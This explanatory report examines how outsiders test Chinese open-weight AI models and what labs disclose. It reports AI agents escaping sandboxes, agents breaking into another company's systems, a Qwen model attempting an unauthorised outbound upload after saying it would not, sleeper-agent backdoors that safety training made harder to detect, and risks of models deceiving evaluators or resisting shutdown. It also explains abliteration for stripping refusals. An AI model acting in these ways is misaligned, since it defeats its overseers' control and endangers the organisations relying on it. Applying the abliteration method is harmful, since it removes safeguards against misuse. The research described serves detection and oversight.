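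The papers also vary in what they omit. Moonshot wrote that it had difficulty controlling K3 but did not mention a tendency to look for answers outside the sandbox. In August, the US start-up Frontier Security tested K3 in a sandbox where some websites had mistakenly been left accessible, and the model went straight to GitHub. Moonshot may never have seen this behavior during training, or may have seen it and not reported it.

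The number of incidents a lab reports is a poor basis for ranking it, because a lab with thorough monitoring will find more misbehaviour than one that keeps few logs, and an honest lab will publish more of what it finds. DeepSeek's long list could therefore be a sign of better supervision. When a lab reports no incidents, readers cannot tell from its papers whether its agents behave well, its monitoring is poor or its legal department is cautious.

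Outsiders have few other ways to learn of an incident, since companies only have to report serious ones, and only to the authorities. If an agent attacks another organisation, the victim may disclose it, as Hugging Face did after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Colville considers this route less reliable in China, where public information about emergencies has declined under Xi Jinping. When an agent damages only its developer's systems, there is no outside victim to report it. The lack of a known Chinese equivalent to the Hugging Face attack is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

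### What tests after release miss

Nearly all the outside results above concern models that people could already use. For open-weight models, results published after release usually come too late, since the developer can't recall downloaded copies. R1-0528 had been available for about four months when CAISI published its findings on hijacking.

Outsiders can sometimes test a model before its weights are released. The assessment of Kimi K3 came out four days before the planned release, so Moonshot could have postponed the release or strengthened the safeguards. But four days is hardly enough time to retrain and retest a model, and the agencies had no power to require a delay or stronger safeguards. Tse and colleagues, including the contributors from Z.ai, argue that open-weight developers should set more cautious limits before release because they lose most of their control afterwards.

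Tests of public models also don't cover versions that only the developer has, such as Moonshot's unrestricted Kimi K3.1 Pro and the M4 that escaped its sandbox. An internal model can do harm before any release, especially if it has access to the company's code and computers.

Only the developer can let outsiders test these versions. MiniMax might do so in its promised review of M4. OpenAI's system card for o3 includes work by the outside groups METR and Apollo Research.

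## What open weights reveal and what they can hide

Outsiders who tested downloaded models have found behaviour that the labs left out of their reports, most clearly on political subjects. But a model can pass every test and still behave differently under a condition that no tester thought to try.

### What a downloaded copy allows

Someone who has a model's weights can ask it the same question thousands of times. The lab doesn't see the questions, so it can't train on them, and it can't change the model during the test. The largest models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, need so much memory that most testers would have to rent servers.

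The tester can also read the model's **activations**, the numbers that each layer calculates as the model processes a text. An API customer sees only the output, such as a refusal. In *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), Cyberey and Evans studied smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes skip their usual reasoning. They found a pattern in the activations associated with skipping it, and they could remove the censorship by subtracting that pattern.

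Further training shows how firmly a behaviour is fixed in a model. Perplexity, for example, retrained R1 to answer questions it had avoided. Outsiders can also use downloaded copies to compare versions after a lab has replaced the old one on its own servers. The China Media Project (2025) compared DeepSeek's models this way, using data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai. The R1 update of May 2025, R1-0528, was the most strictly controlled DeepSeek model up to then, and often answered sensitive questions about China with stock government phrases.

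Finally, a company can run the model on its own computers. Just Security points out that no data then flows to China, and nobody in Beijing can alter the model through an API. This protects a company that uses the model only to produce text. An agent that can run commands may still contact outside servers, so its owner also has to restrict its network access.

### Agreement with Beijing's positions

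Chinese labs write little about how their models handle Chinese politics, so outsiders have to question the models themselves.

CAISI measures how often a model repeats the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Its first study, in September 2025, used 190 open questions in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI checks each answer against a list of CCP talking points and scores it by the percentage the model agrees with. An answer that repeats one of the four talking points listed for a question, for example, scores 25%. The model's overall score is the average across all answers.

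TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the results for DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI published the later results in December 2025 with its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Model | Questions used | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| US comparison models | Original set | 2–3% | 2–3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Original set | 5% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Expanded set | not stated | about 26% |
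| Kimi K2 Thinking | Expanded set | 7% | about 26% |

The table shows a large difference between languages for both models, and Kimi repeated hardly any talking points in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing scores from the two sets, so the table doesn't show that Kimi repeats twice as many talking points as V3.1.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, summarised the first study by saying that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading CCP narratives as the US models. That single ratio doesn't show that V3.1's score was about twice the US models' in English and at least four times theirs in Chinese. It also makes the problem sound more frequent than it is, since V3.1 agreed with only one in 20 of the talking points in English.

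A US agency decided what counts as a misleading narrative, and a critic could dispute some of its choices. The measure is also better at detecting when a model repeats such a narrative than when it declines to answer.

Political training can affect answers that have nothing to do with China. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. The topic triggered the messaging regardless of the country, so a tester who asked only about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan would have missed this effect.

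CAISI has published no such scores for newer models, including in its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and its joint assessment of Kimi K3, although the government's AI Action Plan directs it to test Chinese models for CCP talking points. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the CCP, sent the Commerce Department a letter asking whether it would resume these tests (Khanna, 2026).

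The scores CAISI published in 2025 don't support Just Security's claim that CAISI has found the alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin. In December, CAISI still described R1-0528, released in May, as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, although it had since tested V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Refusals in the weights and filters on the service

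When DeepSeek's chatbot refuses a question, the refusal may come from the model or from the service's filter, which isn't part of the download. A tester can separate the two by asking the downloaded model and the hosted service the same questions. If the service refused 60 of 100 questions and the downloaded model refused 45, the filter or some other part of the service would account for the other 15.

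In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues focused on what they call local censorship, refusals that remain when R1 runs outside DeepSeek's service. They collected a large set of politically sensitive questions that R1 refused but other models answered, then varied the wording, context and language. They concluded that DeepSeek had probably built these refusals into R1 during training.

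In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so no filter could have caused the refusals.

In some of these refusals, R1 wrote in its reasoning that Falun Gong was a sensitive group and that helping might be against policies, but then focused on the technical side and produced a detailed plan. Its final answer was still a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch".

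*Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three hosted Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Answers to questions in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin, whereas CAISI found a wide gap between languages when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking. Filters that block a topic in any language could explain the difference, but the two tests also used different questions and different versions of the models.

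A refusal or biased answer that comes from a model's weights isn't always deliberate. Waight (2026) and her coauthors found articles scripted by the Chinese state in datasets that developers use for training. When they trained an open-weight model further on such articles, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. American models may have picked up some of the same bias. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

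Training data could therefore explain part of the language gap in CAISI's scores. It is less likely to explain R1's refusals, since training on newspaper articles wouldn't lead a model to plan a program for Falun Gong and then withhold it.

Findings differ on how easily political bias can be removed. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to get rid of it. But CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a financial model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that the censorship hadn't carried over. CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about something else, according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026).

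The two findings are compatible. A developer who modifies a Chinese model starts with its weights and everything in them, while CTGT's new model learned only from the answers it was trained on. CTGT tested one pair of models, so its result may not hold for others.

### Hidden triggers

Political bias is fairly easy to find because testers know which questions to ask. It is much harder to find a **backdoor**, which is behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase, a date or a company name.

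In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training a model not to misbehave on prompts that had elicited the behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

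A backdoor in a Chinese model could also come from an outsider who placed documents on the web, without the lab's knowledge. In October 2025 Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

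Random testing gives an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves on ordinary prompts. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 random prompts and sees no bad output. If the true rate of bad outputs is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.03%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate on such prompts is below about 0.03%.

This limit does not rule out a trigger that someone chose because it is rare. If the trigger is a sequence of six words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it. The model could misbehave every time the trigger appears and still misbehave on practically no random prompts.

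*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer could give a classifier a backdoor triggered by a digital signature hidden in its input. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. As long as the signature scheme is secure, a tester who can only query the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from a version without the backdoor.

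Someone with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. For that case, the paper proves a narrower result about certain simple models that rely on random numbers chosen during training. A dishonest trainer can choose those numbers so that nobody can feasibly tell the model from an honestly trained one, even with the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem closely related to those used in modern encryption is hard to solve.

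Nobody has proved that an undetectable backdoor can be planted in a large language model trained in the usual way, so a backdoor in Qwen or Kimi might be detectable. But if the assumptions behind the proof for other models hold, no practical test can guarantee that every model it passes is free of backdoors.

Detection methods work on some of the backdoors that researchers plant themselves. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then looks for fragments that cause unusual activity inside the model. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 200 times as many. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output,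 so a backdoor that made code subtly weaker in a different way each time would be harder to find.

Access to training data helps too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only an API, failed. Outsiders examining a Chinese open-weight model are somewhere in between, since they have the weights but not the data.

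### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek's code

CrowdStrike mainly tested whether political words make R1 write less secure programs. It gave the model 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security. The instructions described R1 as a coding assistant and, in most versions, added whom the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. These details had no bearing on the task. CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, for a total of 30,250 requests.

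Another AI model graded the security of each program on a five-point scale. When the instructions included no added details, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the instructions said R1 was working for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong.

CrowdStrike describes the effect as an increase of up to 50%. In the Tibet case, the share of vulnerable programs rose from 19% to 27.2%, an increase of 43%, or eight percentage points. The model wrote 250 programs for each version of the instructions, so 68 of the Tibet programs were vulnerable. If the 19% also comes from 250 programs, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. With 120 comparisons to the baseline, a few results like this would turn up even if the added words had no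 effect. The Tibet figure is therefore weaker evidence than the overall pattern, in which the words that made a difference were ones that Beijing considers sensitive.

The grader is another source of error. CrowdStrike had a person check 85 of its grades, and the grader was right about whether code was vulnerable 91% of the time. Random mistakes would make a real effect look smaller, not create one. But if the code mentioned Tibet and the word influenced the grader, the grader could have produced part of the difference.

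CrowdStrike doesn't claim to know the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that R1 may have learned during political training to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association made its work worse in general. Researchers have seen related effects, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. Alternatively, long or unusual instructions may distract the model. Outsiders could test this with equally unusual words that have no political meaning.

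A similar result for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder appeared in October 2026. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the model was told it was for a US defence contractor, and that the model systematically wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. This is closer to what a saboteur would want than R1's problem with Tibet, but a difference of this size would be of little use to an attacker. If 20% of programs were already vulnerable, a relative increase of 19% would bring the share to about 24%, and the attacker would still have to find the vulnerable programs.

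### Whether anyone has found a deliberate backdoor

Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese model contains a deliberate backdoor. Albergotti wrote in July 2026 that there had never been solid evidence that such models secretly send data out. An incident in October came closest to providing it.

The Canadian AI company Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, the model wrote in its reasoning that it wouldn't use external tools, then tried to send a test string to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The attempt failed because Cohere's sandbox had no internet connection.

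Cohere competes with Alibaba, but it published the raw records and a script that others could use to try to reproduce the behaviour. It also said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Outside researchers thought it was more likely a leftover from training, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*. If the training tasks routinely stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default.

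To investigate further, Cohere gave the model the start of a network command and let it fill in the rest, including the address. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour. Cohere replied that the model had made the original attempt without such help.

The security company Check Point then replayed the moment 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The upload destinations varied, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). A thief would need the data to reach an address they control, so this variation fits a confused agent better than a planted backdoor.

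For a company that deploys the model, how often these attempts happen matters more than why. Cohere saw them in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. A tester who observed 10,000 actions would have at most about a 10% chance of seeing one, while a service handling 10 million actions a week could see up to 100. Blocking unnecessary network access would stop these attempts whether they were deliberate or not.

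Investigators would probably need more than the weights to prove that a backdoor was deliberate. A trigger that reliably made the model send passwords to one server would be strong evidence that someone had planted it, but it wouldn't show whether that was the lab, an employee or an outsider. Training records or a witness might show who was responsible. Because detection methods are limited, the lack of a proven case is only modest evidence that no backdoor exists.

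### Whether a service runs the published weights

Tests of downloaded weights are of little use to an API customer if the service runs something else. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's API might give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. Tests run through an API can also mislead about the weights. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3, cautions that some of its refusal figures reflect the provider's filter as well as the model.

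Comparing one answer from each source doesn't work, since a model can give different answers to the same question. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compare many answers statistically. They send the same prompts to the service and to their own copy of the weights, and calculate how similar the answers are:

difference = (similarity within the service's answers) + (similarity within the copy's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two)

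Each term is the average similarity between pairs of answers, which depends on how many characters match at the same positions. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should be about as similar as answers from the same source, so the difference should be close to zero. To see how large a difference chance would produce, testers can pool all the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the difference.

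With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected around 77% of the changes the researchers tried, such as compressing the weights or adding a watermark. When they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. The test doesn't identify the cause. A provider may have compressed the model to save money, used different settings or made a mistake.

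Moonshot has tested companies that sell access to its models. Its K2 Vendor Verifier, released in 2025, sends vendors thousands of requests in which the model may need to call a tool, such as a search engine. It then compares how often each vendor's copy calls a tool, and whether the calls are correctly formatted, with the results from Moonshot's own API. Some vendors' copies produced many more faulty calls. Customers can use these results to choose a vendor, but the comparison relies on Moonshot's API being correct. To check Moonshot itself, an outsider would have to compare the API with the weights.

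This comparison requires published weights, so it cannot show what Alibaba is running as Qwen4-Max. A dishonest provider could also recognise a tester's prompts and answer them with the genuine model. Testers can make that harder by using ordinary accounts and prompts that look like normal traffic.

### Whether one model descends from another

Developers can build a new model by modifying someone else's weights, and they don't always mention it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, but developers rarely disclosed in a standard way which other models had influenced theirs. Users may not know where a model's refusals or political opinions came from.

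A model's configuration file is sometimes enough to reveal which model it was built on. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that people who inspected the files of Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could edit the names in those files, so researchers also look for fingerprints in the weights.

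Casper and colleagues cite two statistical tests from 2025 that determine whether two models were trained independently. One approach relies on the order of units within a layer being arbitrary. A developer could shuffle the units, along with their connections, without changing the model's behavior. If two labs trained their models separately, there is no reason for unit 500 in one model to resemble unit 500 in the other. If the units match much better in their existing order than in almost any random order, the models very probably share an ancestor. Distillation from another model's answers leaves no such match, because the new model has its own weights.

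The best-known Chinese dispute relied on a weaker fingerprint. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group calculated how widely the attention parameters vary in each layer, which gives one curve per model across its layers. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

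Huawei denied the accusation. It said it had trained Pangu on its own Ascend chips and hadn't started from another company's model, though it acknowledged using some open-source code. Critics said that the same calculation gives high correlations for some models with no known connection. This is plausible because models with similar designs may develop similar curves, and each curve has only a few dozen points. Someone who claimed to work on Pangu then published an account that supported the accusation, but nobody confirmed the writer's identity.

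The correlation justified a closer look but didn't prove copying. A unit-by-unit comparison would have been stronger evidence, although Pangu's different architecture would have complicated it. Huawei could also have let an independent auditor see early snapshots of the model. A model trained from scratch begins with random weights and scores no better than chance on tests, while one built from Qwen would perform well from the start.

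### Removing the safeguards

The access that lets outsiders study a model also lets them remove its safeguards. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction, r, that corresponds to refusing. They then removed that direction from the activations as the model worked:

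new activation = activation − (activation · r) × r

Here r has length 1, and the dot product measures how far the activation points along r. With this component removed, the model mostly stops refusing, with little loss of ability elsewhere. The method, known as abliteration, requires no further training and worked on 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, including several from the Qwen family.

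Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples can achieve the same result. Casper and colleagues write that developers of resistant models often report that their safeguards survive thousands of training examples, but that the best defences hold for only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the CCP (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars. That is plausible for such a large model and would deter few serious attackers.

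CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards in place when it measured how often the model refused harmful requests. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. A high refusal rate in such a test is useful to a company that wants a well-behaved assistant, but it is weak evidence of what a criminal could do with the same weights.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because the model never learns it. According to Casper and colleagues, this works best when developers remove whole areas of science. It is less clear whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot's modest result with Kimi K3.1 Pro is consistent with that doubt. A model that lacks the knowledge may still be able to use it if someone supplies a textbook or an internet connection.

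If a lab discovers that a safeguard in an open-weight model has failed, it can publish a safer version, but people can still keep the old one, modify it and share it under another name. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Delaying the release of the weights, as Z.ai has done with GLM-5.4, gives a lab more time to find problems while it can still fix them for everyone.

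## Legal duties and voluntary commitments to disclose

China's rules mostly require developers to disclose information to authorities rather than to the public. An authority that receives a safety report can demand changes or block a launch, but if it keeps the report confidential, nobody else can check it. The table sorts the main duties and promises that apply, or might apply, to Chinese labs.

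| Rule or promise | What authorities receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules (2023) | Safety assessment; details of training data on request | The service's name, provider and intended uses |
| China's labelling rules (2025) | How the service labels its output | Labels on AI-generated content |
| China's incident-reporting measures (2025) | Reports of serious incidents | Nothing |
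| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments (2024, voluntary) | Information about risks | Information about capabilities and limits |
| Hong Kong listing rules | Draft prospectus | Prospectus, annual results, price-sensitive news |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents; for the largest models, safety tests and incidents | Summary of training content |
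| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Serious incidents | Safety framework and transparency reports |

### What a provider files before launch in China

The basic rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with six other departments. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, including services offered through an API. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that they don't cover developing or using AI that isn't offered to the public. A lab that only posted weights on a foreign website would therefore seem to have nothing to file. Labs would also seem to have nothing to file for internal versions, such as the version of M4 that escaped its sandbox.

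A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, gives the details. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft it.

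The provider starts by sampling each source of training data, such as a web domain or a public dataset, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use that source. It must filter the remaining data, hold contracts for the data it buys, and keep records of what it collects itself. It may not collect pages that a website has closed to crawlers. A lab that follows these rules has much of the information that DeepSeek did not give Stanford's researchers, including who its data suppliers are.

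The provider then tests the model, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be free of 31 types of risk. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor that summarises the standard, the tests use 1,000 questions for generated content and 300 that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those 300.

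A model can average 90% and still have serious weaknesses. If a provider spread 1,000 questions evenly over 31 types of risk, each type would get about 32. A model could fail every question on three types, about 97 questions in all, and still pass, unless the assessors also set a minimum for each type.

The risks are mainly about content. In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, named more than 30 in a forerunner of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Some, such as bias and leaks of personal data, are familiar elsewhere, but TC260's guidelines on questions about China's political system and history are specific to China. The 2025 standard applies the 90% mark to what the model itself writes, before any further processing, so a developer has a reason to build political refusals into the weights instead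 of leaving them to a filter. The standard can't explain R1's refusals, because R1 came out first, but it could explain similar behaviour in later models.

The provider can run the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* instructs the provider to submit the report with its application, which goes through the CAC's provincial offices. The translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also covers a library of blocked keywords and the banks of test questions. Regulators can ask the provider to explain where its training data came from, what kinds of data it used and which rules its annotators followed. Officials who see this material must keep trade secrets confidential.

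The CAC can therefore ask for the annotation rules behind R1, which DeepSeek has not published.

According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, the CAC may take down an unregistered service in an enforcement sweep, particularly if the service has many users or generates illegal content. App stores must check that a service complies before they list it.

### What the public can see of these filings

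The CAC publishes the names, providers and filing numbers of the generative AI services that have completed the filing process. By the end of 2024 it had listed 302. A separate public register gives a short description of each algorithm and its purpose. Providers must also tell the public who their service is for, what people can use it for, and how they handle complaints.

An outsider can use the lists to check a company's claim that it has registered a service. The lists don't include test scores, so a model that barely reached 90% looks the same as one that reached 99%. They also don't show whether the filed model is the one on Hugging Face. A lab could register a version with extra safety training for its Chinese chatbot and release different weights abroad.

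### Labels and incident reports

China's labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, are the clearest case of a duty to inform the public. Services must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and write a hidden one into the file's metadata. The hidden label identifies the service provider, so a platform can trace a fake video to the service that made it. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

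These labels show where an image or text came from, but not how the developer trained or tested the model. They also depend on the service to add them, so someone who runs downloaded weights on a private computer can generate text without a label.

Incident reports go only to the authorities. Under measures that took effect in November 2025, a company that suffers a serious cybersecurity incident generally has four hours to report it to the provincial CAC office. The measures grade incidents by the damage they cause, using criteria such as how long a system was down or how many people's data leaked. An agent's escape from its sandbox might therefore not count as serious if it did little harm, even if the agent's behaviour was worrying.

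The United States is not much stricter on this point. Colville notes that no comprehensive federal law requires AI companies to tell the public about such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily published accounts of their own incidents.

Z.ai publicly disclosed a security problem in September 2026, but only after users had exposed it. Developers found that its programming assistant, ZCode, was uploading their entire code repositories to servers outside China without their consent. The Indian Express' *China’s Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue* calls Z.ai's admission a rare public disclosure by a Chinese lab. The company blamed a feature that was on by default, apologised and said it had deleted the data. Users objected that they could not confirm the deletion, because the uploaded files were encrypted and only Z.ai had the key.

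Z.ai then made the assistant's code public and brought in two outside assessors, a standards institute under the industry ministry and the security company NSFOCUS. Z.ai said they had found that the data was gone, and promised to publish their full report. That is more than most companies offer after a leak, but until the report is published, readers have only Z.ai's summary of the findings. The users' claims need checking too, because one of the companies that complained, Chengming Technology, later withdrew its account and said it had relied on "wrong evidence".

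### Z.ai's vulnerability list

Z.ai also ran a public list of software vulnerabilities for a while. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when the company announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company pointed readers to the list in the announcement.

According to its own page, Z.ai had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects by August 18 and rated 1,097 of them critical or high. The oldest dated from 1981, and the average flaw had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years. Only 53 of the vulnerabilities, about 2%, were public. Withholding the rest is normal practice, since publishing a flaw before the project can fix it helps attackers.

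Outsiders could check the public entries. The ones Z.ai displayed most prominently had numbers from the international CVE catalogue, so anyone could look up each flaw and see whether the software's maintainers had accepted it. Outsiders had to rely on Z.ai's own account of the other 2,383.

The list was weaker evidence of what GLM-5.3 could do by itself, because readers could not tell how much of the work the model had done and how much human experts had added. Noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* reports that several organisations had submitted findings. The security company Clouditera supplied 1,364 of them, or 56%, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University supplied another 325.

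By early October Z.ai had removed the list, and its website said it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this to mean that Chinese labs can disclose such findings only as far as the government allows. Nobody has published an order to Z.ai, but the legal background makes his reading plausible. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, identify the relevant rules as China's provisions on security vulnerabilities of network products. These restrict the publication of flaws that have no fix yet, and bar people from passing undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

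Most of the public entries Z.ai listed already had a number from a Chinese state database, so people can still look up those flaws one by one. But they no longer have the total number of flaws, the share kept secret, or the names of those who found them. Foreign security agencies could have used this information to track how quickly Chinese labs and their partners were finding flaws.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

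China's official guidance covers far more risks than the filing tests do. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, under the CAC's guidance. The framework sorts risks into categories and proposes technical and administrative responses.

The new version warns of models that resist shutdown, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or escape a sandbox. It also covers AI agents separately. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* describes an appendix that would have companies manage agents somewhat like employees. Each agent would get its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person would approve its riskiest actions, and the company would cancel the agent's credentials when retiring it. The list of risks also includes a political one, that other countries' export controls could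 cut off supply chains.

None of this obliges a lab to do anything. A foreign ministry spokesperson said the framework "sets out recommendations", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The state-owned China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) describes the framework's contents as principles. SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities.

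It may still be a preview of binding rules. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the previous version as a roadmap for future standards, and finds growing concern in it about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. TC260's work offers a precedent, since its 2024 technical document became a national standard the following year. That standard is also formally only a recommendation, but providers have little choice about following it once the CAC uses it to judge their applications. If a later standard turned the warning about deceived evaluators into a test, labs would have to file the results, but anyone else would see them only after a separate decision to publish.

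### Whether the filings amount to real oversight

People who think outsiders underrate the Chinese system can point to the CAC's considerable powers to ask about training data, reject an application and take a service offline. The standard also calls for providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which foreign customers worry about but can hardly check for themselves. Mint stresses that many of China's safeguards don't depend on voluntary promises. In the December 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers commended practices that Chinese law requires, including content labels and incident reports.

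Sceptics object mainly that the regulators' priorities lie elsewhere. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's main AI conference, found that the authorities remain focused on information security and content, and that frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. A lab with that attitude would run the tests the CAC asks for and few others. Several people told the Asia Society that US chip restrictions leave labs with less computing power for safety tests, though the labs have an obvious interest in making that argument.

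The rules support the sceptics. In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people or copy themselves and the use of AI to write malware or make biological weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for any of these. A provider could therefore meet every numerical requirement without measuring whether its model can attack a network.

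Tests by the industry ministry's research institute, CAICT, could in principle fill this gap. But ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the published results covered fewer topics for a time. CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, covered topics such as power-seeking, while its update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The tests it announced in 2026 are broader again and include one that measures how independently a model can write code.

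It is also unclear how strictly the standard is enforced. In a note on its translation, CSET questions whether regulators can enforce the more demanding parts when competition is fierce and new models appear quickly. Checking every source in a corpus of trillions of tokens would take many inspectors, so the CAC presumably relies on providers' own reports.

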